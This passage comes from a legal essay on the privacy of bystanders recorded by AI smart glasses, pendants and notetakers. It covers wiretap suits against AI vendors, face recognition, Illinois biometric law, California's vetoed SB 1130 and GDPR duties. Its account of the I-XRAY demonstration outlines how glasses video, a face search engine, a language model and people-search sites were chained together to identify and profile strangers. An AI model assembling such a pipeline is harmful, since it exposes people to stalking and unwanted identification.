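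Finally, someone may switch on a device and then ask, "Do you mind if I record?" Under a one-party rule, the order doesn't matter because the wearer has already consented. Under an all-party rule, the device has recorded the opening words before the other person has agreed. A meeting app that starts five seconds early probably records nothing confidential, but a pendant that has been running since breakfast may record twenty minutes of a friend's marital troubles before its wearer remembers to ask. If she agrees, her consent covers the rest of the conversation. If she refuses, the wearer can delete the first twenty minutes, but he has already recorded them without her consent.

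### When the vendor is an uninvited listener

The audio a wearer records usually goes to a company, and plaintiffs argue that the company is itself listening to the conversation without the other speakers' consent. If they are right, a friend who agrees to let her host record has not yet agreed to let the company listen.

Most of these suits rely on the California Invasion of Privacy Act, which includes sections 632 and 632.7. Section 631 of the Act prohibits outsiders from intercepting communications in transit. The parties to a conversation can't violate it, because they can't eavesdrop on themselves, so each case depends on whether the vendor is an outsider. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes a split between two approaches to this question.

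Some courts look at what the vendor does with the data. If it only returns a transcript to its customer, they treat it as an extension of the customer, much like a tape recorder. If it uses the conversation for its own purposes, they treat it as a third party. Other courts treat the vendor as a third party if it is able to use the conversation for its own purposes, even if it never has.

*Ambriz v. Google* is the leading case for the capability test. The plaintiffs had called customer service lines, including Verizon's and a home improvement chain's, that used Google's call center software. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the court let the case proceed because Google had the capability to use the calls for its own benefit. The plaintiffs did not need to show that Google had done so. Google had called its software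 the modern equivalent of a tape recorder, according to *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025), an article critical of the ruling.

The case is still at an early stage. The court in *Ambriz v. Google LLC* had earlier dismissed the claim over the Verizon calls, reasoning that California exempts telephone companies and that Google was acting as Verizon's agent. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing Google's motion to dismiss their amended claims. They argued that Google couldn't show consent by relying on the privacy policies of the companies they had called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026).

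The capability test suits people who cannot find out what a company did with their voices, but its breadth is a weakness. Almost any company that handles audio on its servers could exploit that audio, so almost every cloud recording app would count as an eavesdropper, even if the vendor kept its promise to leave the data alone. Under the use test, that vendor would not count as an eavesdropper, but bystanders would have to trust the promise or sue to check it.

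Two rulings by the federal appeals court that covers California have made the capability test harder to use. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, in July 2025, the evidence showed at most that a vendor could read a customer's chat messages, not that it had read them in transit (Mayer Brown, 2025). So a plaintiff who persuades a court that a vendor is an outsider still has to prove that the vendor listened. In *Popa v. Microsoft*, a month later, the court found that a woman whose visit to a pet supply website had been tracked had no injury concrete enough for a federal lawsuit. A company's unused ability to exploit a phone call seems an even less concrete injury.

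Other judges have kept the capability test, though. In November 2025, a federal court in San Diego adopted it in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyzes customers' calls (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). The plaintiff alleged both that the vendor could use the calls and that it did, so she might have won the motion under either test.

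The case closest to that of a dinner guest recorded by someone else's device is *Brewer v. Otter.ai*. Justin Brewer never had an account with Otter, whose notetaker transcribes online meetings in real time, but another participant's notetaker recorded him on a call. He sued in August 2025, and the court combined his suit with three others as *In re Otter.AI Privacy Litigation*. Otter argued that it merely acts for the person who invites it. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) reports that Judge Eumi Lee allowed the main claims to go ahead in August 2026 because the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them to develop its own products.

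The surviving claims against Otter.ai include those under federal and California wiretapping laws and an Illinois law on biometric data. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. O'Connell adds that a claim for invasion of privacy survived only for a plaintiff who described a call with a medical provider, because calling a conversation "sensitive" wasn't enough. The plaintiffs' allegations have not yet been proved. If they are, damages could be $5,000 per violation under the California act, and the greater of $10,000 or $100 a day under federal law.

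*Lisota v. Heartland Dental* had the opposite outcome. Megan Lisota had phoned her dentist's office, which used a RingCentral telephone service that transcribed and summarized calls as they happened and could analyze a caller's tone. She sued only under the federal Act. In January 2026 Judge Lindsay Jenkins accepted that secret listening resembled a traditional invasion of privacy, so Lisota could bring the suit. But the Act exempts providers of communication services that act "in the ordinary course of" business, and the judge found that the exemption applied.

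Courts disagree about how broad that exemption is. Some extend it to any legitimate business purpose, while others require a link between the interception and the service the provider offers. Jenkins didn't need to choose, because RingCentral sold a phone system with AI transcription and analysis built in and couldn't provide it without listening to calls. She distinguished older cases about companies that scanned emails and messages to target advertising, because advertising pays for a messaging service but isn't part of it. Training the algorithms on customers' calls was at least "incidental" to running and improving the phone service.

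Lisota filed an amended complaint in February, and the judge dismissed the case for good on July 24, 2026, according to Becker's Dental's *Judge dismisses AI lawsuit against Heartland Dental*. Busch reports in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO* that Lisota had objected that the defendants' reading would leave the exemption without "any limiting principle". The objection is reasonable, because if the service is whatever the vendor advertises, a company can make more listening "ordinary" by advertising more of it, and the caller never sees the advertisement.

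Training on customers' conversations thus helped the case against Otter survive, but not the case against RingCentral. Part of the difference comes from the laws. Liability under California's section 631 depends on whether the vendor has purposes of its own, while the federal exemption depends on whether those purposes are part of its service. It also matters that RingCentral carried the calls, whereas Otter's notetaker joins meetings that run on services such as Zoom. The maker of a recording pendant would probably find the federal exemption hard to use, because two people talking across a table aren't communicating through the maker's service.

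Farley and Saladrigas expected plaintiffs to respond by suing in states with their own wiretap laws. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in a California state court in July 2026, the plaintiff brought only state claims. She had phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's voice agent, which took her name and credit card number. She heard that the call would be recorded, but argues that this didn't tell her an AI company would receive the conversation and use it for its own purposes. Bleicher and Landis point out that she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy as evidence of that use.

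Her case also makes it less clear who counts as a party. SoundHound's agent was the only other speaker on the call, so the company might argue that it took part in the conversation. She can reply that she called a restaurant. An assistant in a wearer's ear is a simpler case, because it never speaks to the person the wearer is talking to.

Granola captures a meeting's audio from the user's own computer, without sending a visible notetaker. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) quotes its website as advertising that "Other people in the room won't know it's there". The app can post a message in the meeting's chat or put a watermark on the video, but Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies* notes that both are off by default. According to the plaintiff, customers on some plans can opt out of having their meetings used to improve Granola's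 models. The other participants have no account, so they can't change these settings.

Bystanders face a further obstacle in federal court because they seldom know what a device picked up. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit by users over AI features in Gmail and other services, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified any personal information that the software had accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Brewer knew which call Otter had recorded, but a passenger whose voice reached Meta through a stranger's glasses usually wouldn't know it had happened.

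Some bystanders are nonetheless suing Meta. *Feeding the beast* (Hong, 2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, lawyers who had sued on behalf of people who bought the glasses extended the case to people the glasses had recorded. The lawyers argue that even bystanders who notice the glasses and agree to be recorded can't have consented to overseas contractors viewing the images, which may happen in AI mode, because Meta has never told bystanders about it. Meta denies the allegations, and says that it reviews AI data to improve its products, as many companies do, and filters the data to help remove identifying information. That review would count against Meta under the use test, since improving its products is a purpose of its own. Patients have brought similar suits over medical scribes, to which a further body of law applies.

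## Being visible in public and being identified

Recording laws mostly protect what people say. A wearer who films two strangers whispering on a bus may commit a crime because of what the microphone picks up. If he films them for ten minutes with the microphone off, he usually breaks no American law. For images, courts and legislatures mostly ask whether the person in the picture had a reasonable expectation of privacy.

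### Reasonable expectation of privacy

The reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents attached a microphone to the outside of a public telephone booth and listened to Charles Katz's calls about bets. Justice John Harlan set out the test in a concurring opinion, and later courts adopted it. It requires that a person actually expected privacy and that society would recognize that expectation as reasonable. A man who shouts a secret across a street, hoping nobody is listening, may meet the first condition but fails the second.

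In Katz v. United States, Katz used a phone booth made partly of glass, so anyone passing could see him. The Supreme Court reasoned that he had entered it to shut out "the uninvited ear", so his words could be private even though his appearance was not. American law still tends to treat the two separately.

*Katz* limits the government, not a private person wearing camera glasses, but states have used the same test in rules that apply to private people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130 (Reyes)* (2026), a California legislative analysis of a bill on wearable recorders, lists what someone must show to sue over the state's constitutional right to privacy: a legally protected interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances, and a serious invasion.

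The law is lenient toward images for several reasons. The federal Wiretap Act protects conversations, not appearances. People can lower their voices or wait until they are alone, so a quiet remark shows whom they meant it for, but they can't easily go shopping without showing their faces. It is also hard to photograph a public place without including strangers. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American civil law, photographing someone on a public road creates no liability for intrusion because that person's appearance is already open to the public eye.

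Once software can recognize faces, people's inability to hide them is a reason to protect their privacy. They haven't chosen to show their faces to anyone in particular, and they can't change them after someone has copied them.

How much privacy people can expect depends on the place. These are the usual American answers for someone whom a wearer records without asking.

| Place | Expectation of privacy in one's image | Expectation of privacy in one's words |
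|---|---|---|
| Street | Weak | Weak, unless the speakers take care that nobody overhears |
| Gym | Weak on the workout floor, strong in the locker room | Weak on the floor, stronger in a trainer's office |
| Restaurant booth | Weak | Disputed: depends on the noise and the distance to the next table |
| Clinic waiting room | Disputed | Disputed, even for a quiet talk at the front desk |
| Friend's home | Strong against outsiders, disputed against guests | Strong |

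Members on a gym's workout floor can see one another, so taking a picture there may break the gym's rules but rarely breaks a law. The law gives people more protection in the locker room, but that protection is limited. In California, it is a misdemeanor to use a concealed camera to secretly film an identifiable person who is at least partly undressed in a place such as a changing room, for the purpose of viewing that person's body. Consumer Reports told the committee that this offense might not cover glasses, because the wearer doesn't generally hide them.

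Other diners can see a person in a restaurant booth and may overhear some of the conversation, but that doesn't always rule out a privacy claim. In *Sanders v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1999), a reporter took a job at a company that sold telephone psychic readings and filmed a coworker with a camera hidden in her hat. Other employees could see and overhear him, but California's Supreme Court held that he could still sue, because an expectation of privacy can be reasonable without being complete. He had accepted that coworkers might see and hear him, but not that a television network would. The ruling concerned a workplace closed to the public, so a diner would have a weaker case.

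The waiting room is harder to classify. In its objections to the bill, a coalition of business groups led by TechNet, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, described a patient who films a card game with a relative and catches another patient in the background. The groups thought nobody could say whether the other patient had a reasonable expectation of privacy, or whether the answer would change in a hallway near the treatment rooms. This is a real weakness in the test. Everyone in a waiting room can see everyone else, which suggests a weak expectation of privacy, but a picture taken there can reveal a diagnosis, for example if the room is in an addiction clinic.

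In a friend's home, the wearer is usually an invited guest with every right to look around, but a federal appeals court distinguished looking from recording in *Dietemann v. Time* (1971). Two people working for *Life* had visited a man who practiced healing with clay and herbs in his house, secretly photographed him and transmitted the conversation by radio. The court held that a host takes the risk that visitors will repeat what they see and hear, but not the risk that they will transmit it by photograph or recording. Canada's Supreme Court made nearly the same distinction for police wires in *Duarte*. The Workplace Privacy Report, a blog on employment law, describes a more serious case from Britain, where a man who had used smart glasses to record sex with a woman without her consent pleaded guilty to voyeurism. It was the country's first criminal prosecution involving smart glasses.

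### Does being visible mean accepting a recording?

The usual defense of recording in public starts from the fact that people who go out know that strangers will see them. A stranger is allowed to remember, describe or draw what he saw, and a photograph only preserves what he could see anyway. On this view, anyone who goes out has accepted being photographed and can't complain about what happens to the picture.

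The argument explains why a tourist may film a crowded square, which a strict consent requirement would forbid, and it supports protecting people who film a police officer making an arrest. It is weaker at justifying everything that people can then do with the images. In a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, Solove argues that people in public rely on obscurity and expect that others won't be paying attention, watching or listening.

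Suppose a woman gets off a train at a hospital stop, and another passenger sees her and soon forgets her. If he photographs her, he can look at her again next year, and people who weren't there can see her too. If software then matches her face to her name, he has identified her. If it adds her address, her employer and a guess about why she was going to the hospital, he has a profile. Defenders of public recording treat seeing, recording, identifying and profiling as a single act that she accepted by taking the train.

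When she took the train, she accepted that people would see her, and arguably that she might appear in the background of a photograph. It is much harder to argue that she accepted being identified, because a stranger can't learn her name by looking at her face. Lundgren's idea that people consent to what they go out prepared for supports the same conclusion. She had dressed to be seen on the platform, but she could not have prepared for a face search without wearing a mask.

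A defender of public recording can correctly reply that an old classmate on the platform would have recognized her, and that a private detective with a photograph could always have found her name. But the classmate belongs to a small group of people she has met, and she might have recognized him too. A detective costs so much that hardly anyone would hire one to learn the name of a stranger on a train. The remaining disagreement is about what privacy protects. Cheap face search greatly reduces her privacy if privacy depends partly on how likely people are to discover a fact and who they are, but not if privacy protects only facts that others have no lawful way to discover. The first view fits ordinary life better, since people behave differently in a city where nobody knows them.

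The four acts don't always come in order. Glasses could identify someone from a live image without keeping a recording, and software could guess that a passenger is pregnant or drunk without learning who she is. A rule that regulates only recording wouldn't cover either case.

### Two face-recognition cases

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system that showed how little work it takes to profile a person seen in public. One of them wore ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses and streamed the video to Instagram, and a computer program picked out faces in the stream. It passed each face to PimEyes, a commercial search engine that finds other pictures of the same person on the web. A language model then inferred a likely name and occupation from the pages where those pictures appeared. The program looked up the name on a people-search site to find details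 such as a home address and phone number, and sent the results to the wearer's phone. The students tried it on classmates and on strangers in the subway, whom they greeted as though they had met before.

They withheld the code and published instructions for removing oneself from the search services. The demonstration is good evidence that the steps can be combined, but weak evidence of how often they succeed, because the video shows only selected encounters and gives no error rate. It also shows that the glasses were the least important part, since they served only as a camera and services that anyone could already use identified the people. A phone could have supplied the same image, though pointing one at a stranger's face would have been more conspicuous.

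The information each service held was arguably public, and some people had posted the pictures themselves, but they had posted them for visitors to a particular page. The system delivered them to a stranger on a train, together with a home address. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, that would be a new flow of information with a new recipient. The European Union's AI Act addresses an earlier step by banning AI systems that build face databases through untargeted scraping of the web.

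In early June 2026, WIRED reported that the companion app for Meta's glasses contained code for an unreleased feature called NameTag. The feature could capture faces through the glasses and later alert the wearer when it recognized one, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code. Once switched on, the feature would have turned every new face in view into a faceprint, a series of 2,048 numbers describing the person's features, and compared it with all the faceprints in the user's database.

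I-XRAY searched the web for strangers, whereas NameTag would have looked for people the wearer had already captured. To do that, the software would still have had to measure every face to check for a match. According to The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*, NameTag's code also stored unrecognized faces on the phone. A passenger who had never met the wearer could have been stored in his database, unnamed, and matched the next time he saw her.

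Accounts differ on whether the NameTag code was active. EFF described it as present and active but not yet exposed to consumers, while Engadget reported that a security researcher who reviewed the code said no part of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta's servers. Both could be true if the parts worked but customers had no way to start them. Another researcher connected a phone to a computer, added a face to the database by hand, and found that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. So the feature worked at least in part, but these reports don't show that any customer used it on a bystander.

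The app had contained the code since January. The Next Web reported that it was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed nearly all of it in an update on June 5, a day after WIRED's report. Meta denied that the two were connected and said it had made no decision about face recognition. According to EFF, the company would not tell WIRED whether NameTag might return or what had happened to any data from internal tests. An earlier Meta document had proposed launching face recognition in a "dynamic political environment", when the civil society groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. This suggests that Meta expected objections from people who would never own the glasses.

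### Illinois's written release

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, separates recording from identifying more clearly than any other American law. It exempts photographs but covers scans of "face geometry". Before a private entity, which can be an individual or a company, collects such a scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. People whose rights a company has violated can sue without proving further harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. Facebook, now Meta, paid $650 million to settle a suit under this law over face recognition in photos that users had posted, and later shut the feature down.

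Under this law, a wearer on a Chicago bus may photograph the other passengers. If his glasses convert their faces into stored faceprints, he or the company behind the software would probably need a signature from each of them first. Neither can get signatures from everyone on a bus, so the consent requirement in effect bans face recognition of strangers, though the wearer can still keep the photograph.

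### Interpretation without storage

Many uses of AI glasses interpret what is in front of the wearer, give an answer and discard the input, or could be designed to do so. Much of the case for consent rested on what people can later do with a recording, and that reasoning does not apply when nothing is kept. For speech, the federal Wiretap Act can still apply even if the device keeps no sound. There is no comparable general rule for images.

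Suppose a tourist's glasses translate what a shopkeeper tells him. She wants him to understand her, and the translation helps. The federal rule doesn't prohibit this because he is a party to the conversation, and she loses no privacy she was trying to keep. At most, he might owe her a brief explanation. Louisiana enacted a law in 2026 that requires smart-glasses users, with some exceptions, to notify people they are talking with when they record or transcribe, according to Sataua (2026), *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*. Since translation software often turns speech into text first, a tourist in Louisiana might have to tell the shopkeeper he is using it.

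The same glasses could also translate a couple at the next table who have switched to Tagalog to discuss their debts privately. The tourist isn't part of their conversation, and the software tells him what they were trying to keep from others, whether or not it saves any of it. The couple took the risk that another diner might speak Tagalog, but software that understands dozens of languages removes the protection they were relying on. The two uses need different answers, although the device does the same thing in both.

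The strongest case against requiring consent is that of a blind person who uses smart glasses to describe a scene. When the glasses report an empty seat on the left and a woman in a red coat beside it, the wearer learns what sighted passengers can see. If he needed the woman's consent, he would have to ask permission for something sighted people do freely. Accessibility is one of the main applications in the smart-glasses research that Gao and colleagues surveyed.

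The comparison with sight also sets limits. Sighted people recognize their friends, so software that tells a blind man his sister has walked in gives him no advantage over them. Software that names the woman in the red coat, a stranger to him, tells him more than sight would. His need for a description doesn't give the vendor a reason to keep the picture or show it to reviewers. The woman has good reason to object to the company doing that, but not to the wearer's conduct.

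The hardest case is a faceprint that the software compares and then discards. Suppose the wearer has stored faceprints of 200 acquaintances and passes 500 strangers in a day. The software compares each stranger's faceprint with all 200, making 100,000 comparisons, and deletes it if none is similar enough to count as the same person. When this works, the wearer learns only that he doesn't know these people. But the software will sometimes make a false match. At one per million comparisons, the glasses would give a stranger the wrong name about once every ten days.

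The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered something similar in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's software converted the faces in them into numbers, compared the numbers with its users' face templates and did not keep any that failed to match. The court thought the Illinois law could protect people without accounts, but Zellmer lost because the numbers could not identify him and so didn't count as biometric identifiers.

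That is a reasonable answer for the strangers, provided that the software really deletes their faceprints. They can't check whether it does, and NameTag's code for storing unrecognized faces shows that a product can be built to keep them. It is a poor answer for the people in the database. Suppose a woman has moved to another city to escape a violent former husband, who still has photographs from their marriage. His glasses could scan thousands of faces, delete all the others and alert him to hers. The software would hardly harm the strangers, and she is the one whose consent matters. A rule based only on how long the device kept images would not protect her, because his photographs might already be lawful and the new image of her face might last less than a second.

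So the need for consent depends more on whether software tells the wearer something the person hasn't already made available to him than on whether it stores anything. By this test, consent is due from the couple speaking Tagalog and the former wife, but not from the shopkeeper or the woman in the red coat. Difficult cases remain, such as software that tells a salesman his customer is nervous. An attentive salesman could see that for himself, but most would miss it, and the customer would surely want to know about the software.

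### California's SB 1130

California's SB 1130, a 2026 bill, would have created two new misdemeanors, according to the final text on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1130*, 2026). One was using a wearable recorder to capture another person's sound or image without their explicit consent in any part of a place of business where that person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. The other was disabling the light or sound that shows a device is capturing. Each would have carried a fine of up to $1,500, up to a year in county jail, or both.

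The bill would have barred companies from selling wearable recorders in the state from 2028 unless the devices had an indicator prominent enough to alert a reasonable person nearby. It would also have banned products made mainly to defeat the indicator. Knowing violations of these rules would have carried civil penalties of up to $2,500 each.

The bill covered less than its supporters' examples suggested. The legislative analysis cited influencers who wear camera glasses on beaches to film themselves approaching women, and a labor federation described restaurant workers who appeared in viral videos without their consent. A beach isn't a place of business, and a waiter in a full dining room has a weak expectation of privacy, so the bill would have given the women and the workers a more visible recording indicator but no right to be asked.

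The bill was much better suited to recordings of someone on an exam table. Its supporters also cited a woman who noticed during a Brazilian wax that the technician was wearing Meta glasses. The technician said they weren't recording, and the client had no way to check. The bill would have made it a crime to record her without her explicit consent, and prosecutors would not have had to prove that the camera was concealed or that the technician had a sexual purpose. They would still have had difficulty proving that there was a recording.

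The bill defined "capture" as collecting sound or video and either storing it or sending it to another person, and excluded temporary processing that did neither. Glasses that analyzed an image on the device and then discarded it would have been exempt. Glasses that sent the image to a company's servers might not have been, because California's Penal Code counts businesses as persons, as the TechNet coalition had pointed out. An exemption for people with disabilities who use technology for daily living would have covered a blind wearer in either case. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* that this exemption left the status of dual-use devices such as consumer smart glasses unclear.

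Industry had won two changes by the final version of the bill. Manufacturers and software providers were not liable for a customer's recording merely because they supplied the product or service. The final version also barred private lawsuits over the new crimes, while the July version had allowed them for $5,000 or more per violation. The woman on the waxing table would have had to either persuade a prosecutor to act or sue under an older law.

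The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 14 and the Senate by 29 to 10, both above the two-thirds needed for an override, though overrides are rare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. According to Sataua, Newsom agreed that reports of invasive uses "demand a legislative response", but said the bill's definition could cover smartwatches and other everyday devices, causing "significant confusion and unintended consequences". He also said California already banned recording people in places where they reasonably expect privacy, and recording confidential conversations without consent. *Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026) also reported this point. Asked whether the governor would support a narrower bill, Newsom's office referred back to the veto message.

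The first reason is accurate. The bill defined a wearable recorder as anything designed to be worn that could record or transmit sound or video, which includes a smartwatch with a microphone. The legislature exempted ordinary wireless headphones and the headsets that employers give their staff, but not watches. A narrower definition, or a duty that applied only to cameras, could have met the objection.

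The second reason is only partly right. Section 632 already makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation between a doctor and a patient. But the offense of secretly filming people requires undress, a concealed camera and an intent to view the body. A silent video of a fully clothed patient crying in an exam room might meet the concealment condition, but not the other two. The patient might be able to sue under a civil statute on offensive recordings of private activity or under the constitutional right to privacy. SB 1130 would have made the recording a crime.

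The Competitive Enterprise Institute also objected that someone who did the same thing with a phone would not have broken the new law. The bill's defenders can answer that people notice a raised phone. That supports requiring a recording indicator on glasses, which are harder to notice in use. It is a weaker defense of the consent requirement, because a phone propped on a shelf in an exam room records a patient just as secretly as glasses do. A ban on recording in certain places without consent, whatever the device, would have avoided both this criticism and the one about smartwatches.

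Sataua reports that a Pennsylvania House committee advanced a bill in October 2026 that would require recording lights and prohibit wearable devices from using a non-user's biometric data to identify them. The bill would cover a feature like NameTag but might not cover I-XRAY, where the glasses only supplied the video. Places can also keep the devices out. The courts of England and Wales, for example, announced that they would confiscate AI glasses at the door.

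### The free-speech limit

Any American law against recording must satisfy the First Amendment, because publishing news depends on gathering it. The leading recent case is *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, which challenged an Oregon statute that requires a person to inform everyone in an in-person conversation before recording it. Project Veritas, an activist group known for undercover investigations, wanted to record secretly in the state.

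A Ninth Circuit panel first ruled for the group. In *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, Judge Ikuta (2023) held that the statute restricted speech based on its content and was invalid on its face. Courts rarely uphold such laws. One of the statute's exceptions lets people record police officers carrying out their duties, and Project Veritas argued that nobody could tell whether such a recording was lawful without listening to it.

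The full court reheard the case and reversed the result. The decision by Judge Christen (2025), in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, described the statute as a notice requirement with exceptions, including one for recordings made during a felony that endangers human life. The vote was 10 to 2, according to the law firm Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Oregon's Ban on Unannounced Audio Recordings*. The majority agreed that recording conversations to gather news is protected speech. But it found the statute content-neutral, so it applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law may burden speech if it serves a significant public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The majority held that the statute met that test, and that the group had failed to show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones.

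Critics object that the law can treat sound and images differently. *Project Veritas v. Schmidt*, published by the free-speech organization FIRE, says that a person in Oregon may secretly film someone, or publish a written recollection of a conversation, but may not secretly record the audio. FIRE argues that a state that allows the first two can't care very much about the privacy of conversations. The difference is easier to defend than FIRE suggests, because a speaker can deny a written recollection, and a silent video doesn't disclose what anyone said. But camera glasses with lip-reading software could recover some of the words from the video, which would make the distinction harder to defend.

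Project Veritas (2025) asked the Supreme Court to consider whether the rule fails in "wholly public settings", where privacy interests are minimal or don't exist. This is the group's best point, because someone giving a speech in a park has little privacy to protect from a recording. The full court rejected only the challenge to the whole statute, so a later plaintiff could still object to a particular application.

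The ruling makes some rules for smart glasses look legally safer than others. Oregon's duty to inform lets a reporter keep recording after someone objects, so a rule that requires everyone's consent burdens speech more. Requiring consent for every image taken in a street would burden speech even more, in a place where the expectation of privacy is weakest.

Laws against identifying people still allow photography. Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from billions of web pictures, argued that the First Amendment protected it from Illinois's biometric law. In 2021 an Illinois trial judge accepted that making faceprints involves some protected speech, but held that the law survived intermediate scrutiny and let the American Civil Liberties Union's suit continue. This was one trial court's ruling on a company that scanned faces in bulk, and a wearer who wants to identify one person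 might argue the point differently. Even so, a legislature that wants to protect bystanders would find it easier to defend a law against searching for their faces than one against taking their pictures.

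## Who must answer for a recording: wearer, manufacturer or AI provider

American courts mostly judge a recording by what the wearer did, such as whether he joined the conversation or filmed in a locker room. The GDPR places its duties on whoever decided why and how to use the data. That may be a company whose staff have never been near the bystander, so she may be able to hold the company responsible even when the wearer has broken no rule.

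### Controllers and processors

The GDPR covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Hamburg's data protection authority, which investigated Ray-Ban Meta glasses, considers a recognizable face, distinctive clothes or a name badge enough to make someone identifiable, according to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026). The authority also includes anyone the wearer discusses by name with the assistant, so the GDPR can protect people who aren't present, whom American recording laws do not protect.

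A controller decides why and how to process personal data. A processor works on a controller's instructions, like a contractor hired to label images. Parties that decide together are joint controllers, and the person whose data they process can exercise her rights against any of them.

A controller doesn't need to hold the data. Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland kept notes on the people they visited while preaching door to door, as a memory aid and without telling them. In 2018, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the religious community could be a joint controller with its members even if it never saw the notes, because it organized and encouraged the preaching.

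### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does as part of a purely personal or household activity. Without this household exemption, people would need a legal ground for keeping their friends' birthdays on a phone. The CJEU has set the exemption's limits in cases about private individuals with a website or a camera.

The EU's data protection exemption for personal or household activities does not cover publishing information about people on the internet to an indefinite number of people. The EU's Court of Justice ruled this in 2003 in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer whose web pages about her colleagues mentioned that one had injured her foot. In 2019 the court ruled that Sergejs Buivids could not use the exemption either, because he had filmed police officers while giving a statement at a Latvian station and put the video on YouTube.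 It said he might qualify under separate rules for journalism, which also protect people who aren't professional journalists.

After attacks on his family and several broken windows, František Ryneš mounted a camera on his house in the Czech Republic. He published nothing, but the camera also filmed the public footpath. In 2014 the CJEU ruled that video surveillance which "covers, even partially, a public space" is not purely personal (quoted in Courthouse News). The CJEU's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014) notes that Ryneš could still argue that he had a legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. Losing the exemption for purely personal activity meant that he had to justify the camera, not necessarily take it down.

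Read literally, *Ryneš* would deny the household exemption to anyone who films on a street. But the case concerned a fixed camera that recorded continuously, which is more like wearing an always-on pendant than taking a tourist snapshot.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a fairly lenient view of wearers in its *Statement on Smart glasses* of October 13, 2026. The statement exempts someone who shares a photo or video only with a relative or friend, or who uses the glasses for personal translation in a private context. It cites *Ryneš* for the principle that the exemption must be read narrowly, but does not repeat the passage about public space. A wearer who posts footage on a public social media account, or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes, becomes a controller or joint controller, with all the duties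 that follow.

The EDPB left a common case unclear. The example in its statement depends on who receives the picture, while its press release refers to recording family members or friends, which depends on who is in the picture. A man who films a stranger on a tram and sends the clip only to his brother fits the example but not the wording of the press release.

Hamburg's regulator would probably deny him the exemption, because it compares a commuter whose glasses can analyze strangers to the operator of a body-worn camera. It also thinks the exemption ends where a third party suffers a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being recorded covertly. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) reports that, in the regulator's view, wearers generally may not record anyone outside their close family and friends. Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in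 public spaces* reports that Latvia's regulator has said recording in public with smart glasses is not prohibited. Both regulators are interpreting the same regulation, and only the CJEU can give a final answer.

### What the maker and the AI provider owe

The GDPR's household exemption protects only the wearer. The EDPB says in its statement that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for private processing. An AI provider can be a controller when it answers the wearer by analyzing an image from the glasses that shows other people.

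A controller has to inform the people whose data it processes, and the board says companies should not rely on wearers to do this for them. If companies could pass this duty to an exempt wearer, nobody would be legally required to inform the bystander.

But the company has no way to contact her. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the board's view that privacy notices "do not seem sufficient or appropriate to inform non-users". That leaves the device itself to inform them. The board suggests lights visible in many conditions, sounds such as a shutter click, spoken commands, phone alerts for people who opt in, and frames that look different from ordinary glasses. These signals should be difficult or impossible to disable, and the glasses should not record while something covers the indicator.

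The EDPB's statement is preliminary, binds no particular company and names no manufacturer, according to Rijo (2026) in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*. It is still useful to a bystander who complains, because the regulators who adopted it will handle the complaint.

A maker that sells the glasses and receives no data is harder to hold responsible, because the GDPR puts its duties on controllers and processors, and its preamble only encourages product makers to take data protection into account. Suppose the violent former husband in the earlier example ran face-matching software entirely on his own glasses. If a regulator treated his use as personal, his former wife might have no controller to complain about. Hamburg's rule about foreseeable disadvantage would make him the controller, although criminal law would probably help her sooner.

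### When a bystander must be told

Stockholm's public transport company gave its ticket inspectors body cameras. The cameras recorded sound and images throughout a shift and overwrote the footage after a short time unless the inspector saved it (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). Sweden's regulator fined the company 16 million kronor in 2021 for several breaches of the GDPR.

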